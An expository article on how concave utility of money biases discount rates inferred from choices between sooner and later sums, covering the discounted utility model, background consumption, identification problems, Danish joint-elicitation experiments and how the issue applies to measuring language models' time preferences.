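# Utility curvature as a confound when inferring discount rates from language models' choices between sooner and later rewards

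## What a discount rate inferred from choices measures

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a chooser marks down a benefit because it comes later. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so economists and psychologists infer it from choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. AI researchers do the same with large language models. Researchers usually assume that twice the money is worth twice as much to the chooser. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last, which is a form of what economists call utility curvature, a chooser may pass up the larger, later sum without being especially impatient, and the computed rate will be too high.

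If a person finds $100 now and $120 in a year equally good, the usual calculation gives a discount rate of 20 percent, the rate that reduces 120 to 100 over one year (120/1.20 = 100). Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) work through this calculation with the same figures in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. The result is a money discount rate, m, which describes the terms on which this person would exchange dollars now for dollars later.

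Several things could explain those terms. She may doubt that the $120 will arrive, expect prices to rise, or expect to be richer next year and so need the money less. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" for the narrower wish to have utility now rather than later. Curvature concerns the size of the later sum and would matter just as much if both sums arrived on the same day, so it is neither time discounting nor time preference.

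A language model given the same offer answers with a sentence or a letter. It has no expenses and doesn't spend the money in either year. If its answers split evenly between the two sums, the calculation still gives a discount rate of 20 percent, but it is much less clear what that rate describes.

### Discounted utility

The standard framework is the discounted utility model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the chooser. The model adds up the utility of each year's consumption, after marking down later years:

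U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + δ) + u(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Here c is what the chooser consumes in a given year, u converts consumption into utility, and δ is the utility discount rate. Many economists instead use δ for the yearly weight, which is about 0.83 when the rate is 20 percent. Samuelson himself thought it arbitrary to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest, according to Frederick and colleagues.

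For a choice between x dollars now and y dollars after t years, the model reduces to comparing u(x) with D(t) × u(y). The discount function D(t) is the weight given today to utility t years away. Under exponential discounting, the weight falls by the same proportion every year, so D(t) = 1/(1 + δ)^t. Under hyperbolic discounting, it falls fast at first and then more slowly. Takahashi (2009), in *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice*, gives the simplest version, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), and shows that its discount rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt), which shrinks as the delay grows.

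A single question about a one-year delay does not distinguish the two functions. With linear utility, an exponential δ of 20 percent and a hyperbolic yearly k of 0.2 both make $120 in a year equal to $100 now. At ten years, the exponential chooser would need about $619 to match $100 now, and the hyperbolic chooser would need $300. People's answers tend to look hyperbolic. In an experiment by the economist Richard Thaler that Frederick and colleagues recount, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now, which implies yearly rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. A falling rate can also produce preference reversals. Takahashi's example is a person who chooses one cup of coffee now over two cups tomorrow, but prefers two cups in a year and a day to one cup in a year.

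The discount function applies to utility, but experimenters hand out money or the promise of it. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) therefore call the quantity that such experiments observe the required rate of return, and insist that it need not reflect preferences. To infer δ from this rate, a researcher must assume both when the chooser spends the money and what shape u has. Nearly 90 percent of the papers Cohen and colleagues surveyed assumed that people consume a payment when they receive it. One experiment they cite gives reason to doubt this, because over half of the people who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later then waited more than two weeks to cash it.

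The second assumption, often linear utility, is easy to miss in the notation. Takahashi's formula discounts the "subjective value" of a reward. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) write the value of an option as a delay-dependent weight times the reward itself. When a formula uses the dollar amount in place of its utility, any curvature in the utility of money is attributed to the discount function.

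### Curvature and attitudes to risk

A convenient way to write the bend is u(x) = x^(1−r), where r measures curvature. When r is 0, utility is linear and $400 is worth four times as much as $100. When r lies between 0 and 1, utility is concave. At r = 0.5, for example, $100 has a utility of 10 and $400 a utility of 20, so four times the money brings twice the utility. A negative r makes utility convex, with each extra dollar worth more than the one before. (Strictly, the reward comes on top of whatever the chooser already has to spend, her background consumption. The simplest calculations set that to zero.)

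In *Time Preference*, Cheung (2024) points out that someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may dislike waiting, or may not get much out of a second apple. In the $120 example, because utility is concave, the extra $20 adds less than a fifth to the utility of $100, so indifference implies a utility discount rate below 20 percent.

To say how far below, a researcher has to measure r, often from choices between lotteries. These choices can be used to measure r because, under expected utility theory, a chooser values a lottery by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability. If a coin toss pays $100 or nothing, its expected utility with r = 0.5 is half of 10, or 5, which is also the utility of $25 for certain. That $25 is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the chooser values as much as the lottery. The certainty equivalent would be $50, the average payout,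 for a chooser with linear utility, and about $71 for one with r = −1.

Preferring a sure $50 to the coin toss is risk aversion. Under expected utility, only concavity can produce it. The theory weights each outcome's utility by its stated probability, so the toss is worth less than its average payoff only if the average of the two utilities is below the utility of the average payoff, which is what it means for the utility curve to be concave.

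In other theories, a chooser can be risk averse without having curved utility. Suppose her utility is linear but she treats a 50 percent chance as if it were 40 percent. Her certainty equivalent for the coin toss for $100 is then $40, and a researcher who assumed expected utility would report an r of about 0.24. There is a good deal of evidence that people weight probabilities unevenly. Frederick and colleagues raise this as an objection to a related proposal, which is to avoid curvature by varying the chance of a fixed reward instead of its size.

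A chooser can also be strongly risk averse when the curvature that matters for discounting is slight. This can happen in models that Cohen and colleagues describe, which add up discounted utility over time and then apply a second curved function to the total before averaging over possible outcomes. The second function preserves the order of the totals, so it changes choices between lotteries but not choices between sure, dated sums.

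### Price lists and switch points

If a person takes $100 now over $120 in a year, we learn only that her money discount rate is at least 20 percent. Experimenters narrow the range with a price list, an ordered set of paired choices in which one amount changes step by step. The sooner sum might stay at $100 while the later one rises from $105 to $110, $115, $120 and so on. When the later sum is smallest, almost everyone takes the money now. As it rises, most people switch to it at some amount, called the switch point. A person who refuses $115 and accepts $120 has a money discount rate between 15 and 20 percent.

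An experimenter can use the same kind of list for lotteries, offering the same coin toss each time against sure amounts of $10, $20, $30 and so on. The toss's certainty equivalent lies between the last sure amount the chooser rejects and the first it accepts.

Inferred discount rates depend on how the experimenter asks the question, and correcting for utility curvature does not remove errors of this kind. Frederick and colleagues warn of anchoring. People who have just compared $100 now with $103 next year are more willing to wait a year for $120 than people whose first comparison was with $140. Asking directly for an indifference point avoids this anchor, but the inferred rate then depends on which amount people are asked to supply. When Frederick and Daniel Read asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a rate of nearly 17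 percent a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, which implies a rate of a little over 2 percent.

### What counts as a choice by a language model

A person records a choice by ticking a box, but for a language model the researcher has to decide what counts as a choice, and there are three usual options.

The simplest way to record a model's choice is to present options A and B and ask for one letter. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) does this with models that answer at once. It lets models with a reasoning mode write out their reasoning first, then reads the letter after a fixed marker. A researcher can also ask the same question many times and record the share of answers that favour the later sum, since models usually generate text by random draws and their answers may vary. A third method requires no draws. Before each token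 (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the researcher reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B".

The last two methods should agree when the letter is the first thing the model writes and the draws follow the computed probabilities. However, *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues in which the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the one the model gave in its written answer, especially in models that were worse at following instructions. It also reports that models favour certain option labels regardless of the options' content.

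For a model, the natural switch point is the later amount at which the share of "later" answers passes one half, though an even split need not mean indifference. A model that always answers "A" will choose the later sum exactly half the time if the experimenter alternates the order. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. In some prompts they set a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. The model picked the ten-year option 47 to 53 percent of the time because of the options' position in the prompt, not because it was uncertain between them. Some frontier models chose the option that could meet the deadline in 95 to 100 percent of cases. Because position can affect some models' choices this way, a researcher should look at each ordering separately before reading a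 switch point off the average.

Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly what they preferred, the models chose one of these extra options in 48.2 to 100 percent of cases. Those questions were not about money and dates, where models may choose "depends" less often. Still, a single "A" on a price list is weak evidence of a preference until the model repeats it.

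A language model's "preference" need only mean a regularity in its answers, with no claim about inner wants. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found strong and reproducible leanings among answers with no right choice. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026), which covers air travel, restaurants and consumer products, found that the most probable choices of nine open-weight models settled quickly under repeated sampling and differed more between models than between wordings. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites a body of work in which models' judgments shift with option order and surface form, or form cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A. *Utility Engineering* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, that models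 have coherent value systems which emerge in training. Researchers can measure a discount rate without settling that dispute if a model's answers are orderly enough for a curve to fit them, which they can check for each model.

### Why researchers want the number

A discount rate inferred from a model's choices might help predict how it will decide when near-term gains conflict with long-term consequences, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that developers are deploying models to make such decisions. The rate can also be used to compare models with people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard human questionnaire and report that the models discount several times less steeply than humans do. A third use is to check the advice models give. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses prompts in which a user describes an offer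 of one sum now or another later and asks the model which to take.

Utility curvature matters more for some uses of an inferred discount rate than for others. Someone who only wants to know whether a model will advise taking $100 now or $120 in a year can use the money discount rate, because the advice is about money. Curvature matters more for prediction, because a rate inferred from small cash offers carries over to larger stakes, or to consequences that are not in dollars, only if it reflects how the model treats delay and not how it treats amounts. It also matters for comparisons with people. A person and a model could have the same utility discount rate but different money discount rates, merely because the value of extra dollars falls faster for one than for the other. For these uses, a researcher who computes a rate from choices between sooner and later sums has to determine how much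 of it is discounting and how much is curvature.

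## Why concave utility inflates the computed rate

A researcher can use one indifference point to compute a money discount rate and, given a value for r, a utility discount rate. The bias is the difference between the two rates. Worked examples without a named study are illustrative calculations.

### The conversion formula

Suppose a chooser is indifferent between x₁ dollars now and x₂ dollars after t years. Under linear utility, the discounted later sum has to equal the sooner one:

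x₁ = x₂/(1 + m)^t, so 1 + m = (x₂/x₁)^(1/t)

Now let utility take the power form x^(1−r), with r below 1, and suppose that she has no background consumption. The two options must have the same discounted utility:

x₁^(1−r) = x₂^(1−r)/(1 + δ)^t

Rearranging gives (1 + δ)^t = (x₂/x₁)^(1−r). The t-th root of x₂/x₁ is 1 + m, so:

1 + δ = (1 + m)^(1−r)

Under these assumptions, the relationship between the two rates does not depend on the amounts or the delay, so a researcher who knows r can convert a published money discount rate into a utility discount rate without going back to the original questions.

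For $100 now against $120 in a year, m is 20 percent. If r is 0.5, then 1 + δ is the square root of 1.2, or about 1.095, so the utility discount rate is about 9.5 percent. The later sum is 20 percent larger but has only about 9.5 percent more utility, so that rate is enough to make the two options equal.

When rates are low, the utility discount rate δ is close to (1 − r) times the money discount rate m. At higher rates the correction is proportionally larger. Frederick and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person who is indifferent between $100 this year and $200 next year, which implies a money discount rate of 100 percent. At r = 0.5, the utility discount rate is 41 percent. They remarked in 2002 that researchers rarely discussed this problem, but Andreoni and Sprenger (2009) called it a "well-known bias" in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*.

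Any concave utility curve, not just the power form, produces this bias if zero dollars have zero utility, because utility per dollar then falls as the sum grows.

Convex utility reverses the bias. At r = −1, $120 has 1.44 times the utility of $100, so δ is 44 percent. A researcher who assumed linear utility would report 20 percent and greatly overstate the chooser's patience.

Concavity also exaggerates negative rates. Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $90 in a year has a money discount rate of −10 percent, because she would give up money to have it later. At r = 0.5 her utility discount rate is only −5.1 percent. In this simple case, concavity moves the money discount rate away from zero in either direction but cannot change its sign. If δ is zero, m is zero too, whatever the value of r, so concavity can't make a perfectly patient chooser look impatient.

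The formula fails when r is 1 or more. The power form must then be rescaled so that utility still rises with money, and the rescaled form gives zero dollars a utility of minus infinity. Each option pays nothing on one of the two dates, so a chooser with no other resources would value both at minus infinity and could not compare them. Values of r this high make sense only if the chooser has other resources to spend.

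The conversion is easier to see with continuously compounded rates, which treat discounting as happening at every instant instead of once a year. A yearly rate of 20 percent corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1.2), or 18.2 percent. Taking logarithms of the conversion formula gives:

ln(1 + δ) = (1 − r) × ln(1 + m)

At r = 0.5, power utility halves every continuous rate. The three rates from Thaler's experiment are continuous, so 345, 120 and 19 percent become about 173, 60 and 9.5 percent. They still fall in the same proportion as the delay grows. With no background consumption, power utility can therefore explain part of why the rates are high, but not why they decline.

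### Background consumption

People who take part in experiments usually have other money to spend. Let ω be what the chooser consumes at each date without the reward. If she takes the sooner sum, she consumes ω + x₁ now and ω later. If she takes the later sum, she consumes ω now and ω + x₂ later. Writing D for the discount factor, indifference means:

u(ω + x₁) + D × u(ω) = u(ω) + D × u(ω + x₂)

Solving for D gives:

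D = [u(ω + x₁) − u(ω)] / [u(ω + x₂) − u(ω)]

She now values each reward by the utility it adds to what she already has. With r = 0.5 and background consumption ω = 100, receiving $100 raises her utility from 10 to 14.14, a gain of 4.14. Receiving $120 raises it from 10 to 14.83, a gain of 4.83. The discount factor is 4.14/4.83, or about 0.857, so the utility discount rate is 16.7 percent, compared with 9.5 percent when there was no background consumption.

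| Background consumption at each date | Utility discount rate δ, if m = 20% and r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| $0 | 9.5% |
| $100 | 16.7% |
| $1,000 | 19.4% |
| $10,000 | 19.9% |

*Illustrative calculations for $100 now against $120 in a year.*

The bias shrinks because a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. If ω is $10,000, the hundredth extra dollar is worth nearly as much as the first, and the gain from a reward is close to its amount times the slope of the curve at ω. That slope appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels, leaving x₁/x₂, which is the answer under linear utility. A closer approximation for a one-year delay is:

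1 + δ ≈ (1 + m) × [1 − r(x₂ − x₁)/(2ω)]

At ω = 1,000 the term in square brackets is 0.995, which lowers the rate from 20 to 19.4 percent. The bias therefore depends on the size of the difference between the two rewards relative to background consumption. Someone with r = 0.5 has strongly curved utility over her whole budget, but at this ω the curvature barely changes the rate computed from her choice between $100 and $120.

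This is the usual defence of linear utility, and it works if people add the reward to everything else they have. Frederick and colleagues doubt that they do, citing a large body of evidence that people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. If so, utility may curve substantially even over small sums. They also cite a 1996 experiment by Gretchen Chapman, who measured her subjects' utility for money separately and found it strongly concave over the amounts in her questions. Correcting for this curvature substantially lowered the discount rates. By contrast, Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt, in *Intertemporal Tradeoffs for Gains and Losses*, used sums in the thousands of euros because utility tends to be close to linear for small amounts.

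So ω in the formula is whatever the chooser treats as her starting point, which may be far less than her income. A language model has no income, so a researcher can't look up a value for ω. The prompt may describe a user's finances, but the model's answers might not reflect them.

Comparing choices at different reward sizes can give a clue about curvature. With power utility and ω = 0, multiplying both sums by ten leaves the choice unchanged. With positive background consumption, larger rewards reach further along the utility curve, and the money discount rate rises. If ω is $100, r is 0.5 and the true δ is 10 percent, a chooser needs $11.03 in a year to match $10 now, but $1,159 to match $1,000. The money discount rates are 10.3 and 15.9 percent. People usually discount large sums less than small ones, which economists call the magnitude effect, so a constant ω added to a power function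 can't fully explain their choices.

Both versions of the formula also assume that the chooser spends each reward when she receives it. A person who can borrow and save freely at a market interest rate should take whichever sum has the higher present value at that rate and rearrange her spending afterwards. Her choices would then depend on the interest rate, regardless of r or δ. Frederick and colleagues think many people ignore the option of borrowing and saving, since inferred rates are far above market rates. In their example, someone with several thousand dollars in a bank account earning 4 percent has no good financial reason to prefer $100 today to $150 in a year.

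### How a constant discount rate can look hyperbolic

When a chooser has background consumption, curvature can also change how the computed rate varies with the delay. For example, suppose a chooser has square-root utility (r = 0.5), background consumption of $100 and a constant continuous utility discount rate of 10 percent. A researcher asks her what sum now would be as good as $1,000 after each of several delays, and computes a continuous money discount rate from each answer.

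| Delay | Equally good sum now, ω = 100 | Money rate, ω = 100 | Money rate, ω = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $859 | 15.2% | 20% |
| 5 years | $478 | 14.7% | 20% |
| 10 years | $243 | 14.1% | 20% |
| 20 years | $73 | 13.1% | 20% |
| 50 years | $3.15 | 11.5% | 20% |

*Illustrative calculations with continuously compounded rates and a true utility discount rate of 10%.*

With no background consumption, the computed rate is wrong by the same amount at every delay. With $100 of background consumption, the computed rate falls from 15.2 to 11.5 percent as the delay grows, so a researcher who assumed linear utility would conclude that this chooser discounts hyperbolically.

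Comparing her answers with those of a chooser who has the same 10 percent discount rate but linear utility shows why. At one year, the linear chooser would ask for $905 now, about 1.05 times the $859 in the table. At 50 years, the linear chooser would ask for $6.74, or 2.14 times the $3.15 in the table. The ratio grows with the delay but never exceeds 2.16, because once the immediate sum is small compared with ω, the utility curve over that sum is practically straight, and making the sum smaller has almost no further effect. Curvature therefore adds a limited total amount of apparent discounting, which comes to less per year as the delay grows. When ω is zero, the curve doesn't straighten out for small sums, so the apparent discounting keeps growing in proportion to the delay.

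Whether concave utility makes the computed rate fall with delay depends on which reward the researcher holds fixed. In the table, the later reward stays at $1,000 and the sooner sum adjusts. If the sooner reward is instead fixed at $100 and the later sum adjusts, the same chooser has a money discount rate of 11.8 percent at one year, 12.6 percent at ten and 16.5 percent at 50. The later sum grows with the delay and reaches flatter parts of the curve, so she appears to become more impatient at longer delays. Thaler's respondents started from a fixed sooner sum, $15, but their rates fell, so curvature with constant background consumption does not explain his result.

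Concave utility combined with a constant discount rate does not produce preference reversals. If the researcher postpones both rewards by ten years, the constant rate reduces both utility gains by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. A hyperbolic chooser may switch to the later reward, like the coffee drinker in Takahashi's example. Adding the same delay to both options can therefore distinguish genuine hyperbolic discounting from the apparent hyperbolic discounting that concave utility produces.

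The test no longer works if background consumption changes over time. Suppose a chooser with square-root utility doesn't discount at all, and expects her consumption to rise from $100 this year to $121 next year and then stay there. An extra dollar next year will be worth only 10/11 as much to her as an extra dollar today. Offered a very small reward, she will appear to discount it at 10 percent over one year. Over ten years, the reward's value still falls only to 10/11, so she will appear to discount it at about 1 percent a year. If both rewards arrive after the rise, she will appear not to discount at all, so her preference can reverse when both rewards are delayed by the same amount. Making the rewards smaller does not help, because the slope of the utility curve differs between the two dates.

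Noor (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model*, used this mechanism to reinterpret Thaler's data. He assumed no discounting and a utility function in which each additional dollar of consumption is worth a constant percentage less than the one before. He then calculated how much people would have to expect their monthly consumption to rise to explain their answers. If the reduction is about 1 percent per dollar, the required rise is $26 after one month, $104 after a year and $151 after ten years. With a weaker curvature of about 0.3 percent per dollar, which he took from a study of car insurance choices, the figures are $90, $371 and $571.

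These increases are small enough to be believable for students, who make up many of the participants in such experiments. Noor suggests that students short of cash may be the most likely to volunteer, and cites a study in which 76 undergraduates rated how much slack they expected in their budgets. The average rating was 7.0, on a scale where 10 meant much more slack in a month than today.

The curvature Noor needs is harder to accept. If marginal utility falls by 1 percent per dollar, an extra $100 a month would reduce the value of a further dollar by 63 percent. Noor acknowledges that some studies find much less curvature, and that the required increases in consumption would then be drastic. Noor (2007), an earlier paper with the same title, argues more broadly that under power utility, the standard model can accommodate all the popular findings, including preference reversals, if people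 add rewards to their consumption plans and expect those plans to change. The exceptions are violations of basic requirements such as transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

This explanation is difficult to test because a researcher who can choose any path of background consumption after seeing the answers can make almost any pattern of choices fit a constant discount rate. Noor recommends asking people what they expect. With a language model, an experimenter can state a constant income in the prompt, though the model may not use the information.

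### The identification problem

If answers are consistent with a constant money discount rate of 20 percent, and ω is zero, the conversion formula gives a utility discount rate for each possible value of r:

| Curvature r | Utility discount rate δ |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31.5% |
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.75 | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% |

*Illustrative calculations for m = 20% and ω = 0.*

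Every row predicts the same choices. For example, a chooser with linear utility and a 20 percent discount rate values $432 in two years at 432/1.44, or $300 now, and so is indifferent between the two. A chooser with r = 0.5 and δ = 9.5 percent is also indifferent, because the later sum has a utility of 20.78, which two years of discounting reduce to 17.32, the utility of $300. Raising the later sum by a dollar would make both choosers prefer it. More questions of this kind, with other amounts and delays, make the estimate of m more precise but don't help identify which row is right, at least when choices contain no random error.

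The problem extends beyond power utility. Benoît and Ok (2005), in *Delay Aversion*, give a general version, which they trace to a 1982 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a chooser values x dollars at time t at α^t × u(x), where α is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For any other factor β between 0 and 1, raising this expression to the power ln β/ln α turns α^t into β^t and u(x) into a new utility function. Because the power is positive, this preserves the ranking of options. The new discount factor and utility function therefore fit every choice between single dated sums exactly as well as the old ones.

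Benoît and Ok conclude that discount factors inferred from such choices can't meaningfully compare two people's attitudes to delay. The same applies to comparing a person with a language model. Suppose a person's choices imply a money discount rate of 20 percent and a model's imply 10 percent. These choices alone don't show which is more impatient. If both have linear utility, the person discounts twice as steeply. But if the person's r is 0.5 and the model's is 0, their utility discount rates are 9.5 and 10 percent, so the model is slightly more impatient.

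If background consumption ω is known and constant, different values of r imply different patterns across amounts and delays. A researcher can infer r from those patterns, but only by assuming that utility has the power form and that discounting is exponential. Without those assumptions, a falling money discount rate might instead come from hyperbolic discounting with linear utility. The estimate of r therefore depends heavily on assumptions the researcher made before looking at the data.

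To separate r from δ, a researcher needs a different kind of question, most commonly a choice between lotteries. Economists used lottery choices for the best-known estimates, which come from Denmark. These choices help only if the same utility curve applies to both risky choices and choices over time.

Curvature can also be estimated from choices between combinations of payments on two dates. Abdellaoui and colleagues asked students in Rotterdam to compare a 50 percent chance of €500 now plus a sum in a year with a 50 percent chance of €2,000 now plus a smaller sum in a year. An interviewer varied the sum in the first package until the student was indifferent. That sum then became the smaller one in the next comparison, and so on for six steps. Because the immediate lotteries stayed the same and the other payments always came after one year, each step added the same amount of utility, whatever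 the student's discount rate. For the median answers, the sum rose by €570 in the first step and €750 in the sixth, a sign of mild concavity. The fitted power function had an r of 0.16, which would reduce a money discount rate of 20 percent to a utility discount rate of 16.5 percent.

The researchers had measured each student's utility, so they could compute discount rates without assuming a shape for the curve. The median rate for gains was 12.8 percent a year at a delay of three months and 8.0 percent at four years, a milder decline than earlier studies had reported under linear utility. They caution that their larger sums and their use of choices instead of stated amounts may also have contributed. Assuming linear utility for the same students raised the median rates only slightly, but it often changed individual students' rates substantially. Of the 67 students in the analysis, 38 had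 concave utility for gains and 17 had convex utility, so a single correction based on the median would have moved the rates of those 17 in the wrong direction.

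## Human experiments that measure risk attitudes and discounting together

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, asked a sample of Danish adults to choose between lotteries and between sooner and later sums of money. They estimated utility curvature and discounting together from all the answers, an approach called joint elicitation. The estimated discount rate was 25.2 percent a year when they assumed linear utility and 10.1 percent when they accounted for curvature.

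### The lotteries and the dated payments

The experiment took place in June 2003, with 253 people representing the adult population of Denmark. Andersen, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2014) reused the data and described the design in *Risk and Time Preferences of Entrepreneurs*.

The lottery lists follow a format that Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002. Each row offers a choice between lottery A, whose two prizes are close together, and lottery B, whose prizes are far apart. In one list, A paid 2,000 or 1,600 kroner and B paid 3,850 or 100. Both lotteries gave a 10 percent chance of the higher prize in the first row. That chance rose by ten points in each row, so the tenth row was a choice between a certain 2,000 kroner and a certain 3,850. Most people start with A and switch to B in a later row. A chooser with linear utility switches in the fifth row, the first in which B's average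 payout is higher than A's. A chooser with r = 0.741 and 118 kroner of background consumption, the values in the Danish study, switches in the seventh. The Danish study used four sets of prizes, ranging from 50 to 4,500 kroner.

The other lists offered a choice between 3,000 kroner in one month and a larger sum later, with delays of up to 24 months. The later sum included interest at yearly rates from 5 to 50 percent, compounded quarterly as Danish banks do on overdrafts, so for a one-year delay it ranged from 3,153 to 4,805 kroner. The lists also showed the interest rates. An earlier experiment by Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams found that people discount less when they can see the rates, so the Danish discount rate for money might have been higher without them.

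Neither sum was available on the day people made their choices. If the sooner payment had been immediate, people might have preferred it because they doubted that the later one would arrive, or didn't want to have to remember to collect it. Delaying both payments by at least a month attached the same doubt and inconvenience to each. It also meant that the experiment couldn't detect any special preference for immediate money.

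Participants had a 10 percent chance of being paid for one of their lottery choices, and the same chance of being paid for one of their choices between sums paid on different dates. In later Danish tests, paying everyone for certain made no difference to estimated risk attitudes or discount rates.

### The joint likelihood

The researchers looked for the values of r and δ that made the observed answers most probable. To do this they needed a formula for the probability of each answer. For a lottery with a chance p of the higher prize, expected utility is:

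EU = p × u(ω + high prize) + (1 − p) × u(ω + low prize)

where u(x) = x^(1−r). The chooser usually takes the lottery with the higher expected utility, but sometimes makes mistakes. In Holt and Laury's version, the probability of choosing B is:

P(B) = EU_B^(1/μ₁) / [EU_A^(1/μ₁) + EU_B^(1/μ₁)]

The noise parameter μ₁ controls how often the chooser makes mistakes. When it is close to zero, she almost always takes the better lottery, and when it is very large, she chooses at random. With μ₁ = 0.04 and the Danish values of r and ω, she picks B in the sixth row of the list above 21 percent of the time and in the seventh row 54 percent of the time.

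For the dated sums, suppose that x₁ arrives after t years and x₂ arrives τ years after that. The discounted utilities are:

V_A = u(ω + x₁)/(1 + δ)^t + u(ω)/(1 + δ)^(t+τ)

V_B = u(ω)/(1 + δ)^t + u(ω + x₂)/(1 + δ)^(t+τ)

These replace EU_A and EU_B in the choice formula, with a separate noise parameter μ₂ because choosing between dated sums may be easier or harder than choosing between lotteries. The researcher then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the answers:

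ln L(r, δ, μ₁, μ₂) = Σ ln P(lottery answers) + Σ ln P(dated answers)

and searches for the four values that make this total as large as possible. If the list allows people to state indifference, that answer counts as half a choice of each option.

Both sums contain r, but only the second contains δ. The estimate of r comes mostly from the lottery answers, because dated choices alone give little information about it. The dated answers then determine δ. A researcher could estimate r first and then treat it as known, but estimating all the parameters together carries uncertainty about r into the standard error of δ. The standard errors must also account for the dependence among the dozens of answers each person gives.

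### Reproducing the correction by hand

Andersen and colleagues (2008) estimated r at 0.741 in Denmark, with a standard error of 0.048. They set background consumption at 118 kroner, roughly what a Dane spent in a day.

A money discount rate of 25.2 percent means that 3,000 kroner is as good as 3,756 a year later. The extra month before the first payment reduces both options by the same factor and can be ignored. With 1 − r = 0.259, the three utilities needed are:

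- u(118) = 118^0.259 = 3.440
- u(3,118) = 3,118^0.259 = 8.034
- u(3,874) = 3,874^0.259 = 8.498

The sooner payment adds 4.594 to utility and the later one adds 5.058. The discount factor is 4.594/5.058, or 0.908, which corresponds to a utility discount rate of 10.1 percent. This one-year calculation for an average chooser gives the same answer as the full estimation.

The converted discount rate is sensitive to the estimate of r. The same money discount rate converts to 11.7 percent if r is two standard errors lower, at 0.645, and to 8.7 percent if r is two standard errors higher, at 0.837.

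With ω = 0, the conversion formula would give 1.252^0.259 ≈ 1.060, or a rate of 6.0 percent. So a day's spending money, which is under 4 percent of the sooner payment, accounts for about four percentage points of the estimate. Using a single day is also hard to defend as a description of behaviour, because it treats people as if they spent 3,000 kroner in a day. If they spread each payment evenly over ten days, the calculation is the same as with ω = 1,180, apart from the small amount of discounting within those days.

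However, a researcher who changes ω must also re-estimate r, because with more background consumption it takes a larger r to explain the same choice to turn down lottery B. The table compares the two calculations.

| Background consumption ω (kroner) | δ if r stays at 0.741 | r that fits the same lottery switch point | δ with that r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 0.65 | 8.2% |
| 118 (one day) | 10.1% | 0.74 | 10.1% |
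| 1,180 (ten days) | 15.8% | 1.36 | 10.1% |
| 11,800 (a hundred days) | 22.8% | 6.7 | 9.4% |

*Illustrative calculations for 3,000 kroner against 3,756 a year later, using the lottery list with prizes of 2,000, 1,600, 3,850 and 100 kroner. For r above 1, the power function is divided by 1 − r.*

The choice of ω almost entirely determines δ when r is held fixed, but δ stays between 8 and 10 percent when r is refitted for each ω, because the lottery prizes and the dated payments cover much the same range of money. The lottery answers show how strongly utility bends over that range, and different pairs of r and ω describe nearly the same bend. An r of 0.741 therefore has little meaning without the ω of 118 kroner that goes with it, and it should not be combined with another value of ω.

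The stability in the last column depends on people treating lottery winnings and dated payments the same way. If they think of a lottery prize as money to spend in one day but spread a dated payment over ten days, r is 0.741 and ω is 1,180 for the dated choices, so the discount rate is 15.8 percent. More generally, people's utility function for lottery choices may differ from their utility function for choices over time. Cheung (2019), in *Eliciting utility curvature in time preference*, found utility much closer to linear when he measured it from choices over time.

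Andersen and colleagues (2008) describe their discount rates as more in line with what people would consider reasonable. That's a weak argument for correcting for utility curvature, since a large enough risk aversion coefficient r would bring any positive money discount rate down to a reasonable level.

### Replications

An experiment at a French business school used the same method with 87 students. The lottery prizes were a tenth of the Danish numbers, in euros instead of kroner. Students also chose between €300 in one month and a larger amount after two months, six months, one year or two years. With ω set at €12, the average r was 0.515 and the average utility discount rate was 12.1 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, given the model) of 9.9 to 14.5. Under linear utility, the average rate was 22.8 percent (interval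 19.2 to 26.8).

If €300 now is as good as €368.37 in a year, the same hand calculation with r = 0.515 and ω = 12 gives a utility discount rate of 12.7 percent. The correction is smaller than in Denmark because the estimated curvature is smaller.

The curvature may be smaller partly because the French choices were hypothetical. The students received course credit and a chance of winning a €20 voucher, whatever they answered. Holt and Laury found that people accept more risk when no real money is involved, and that the difference grows with the size of the prizes. If the French students did the same, their r is too low for choices about real money, and the correction is too small.

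A later Danish experiment, conducted in 2009 with a representative sample of 413 adults, found an average utility discount rate of 9 percent. Andersen and colleagues (2014) give 7 to 11 percent as the typical range once researchers control for concave utility. Most of the studies behind that range are Danish and share the same authors, so they are not fully independent.

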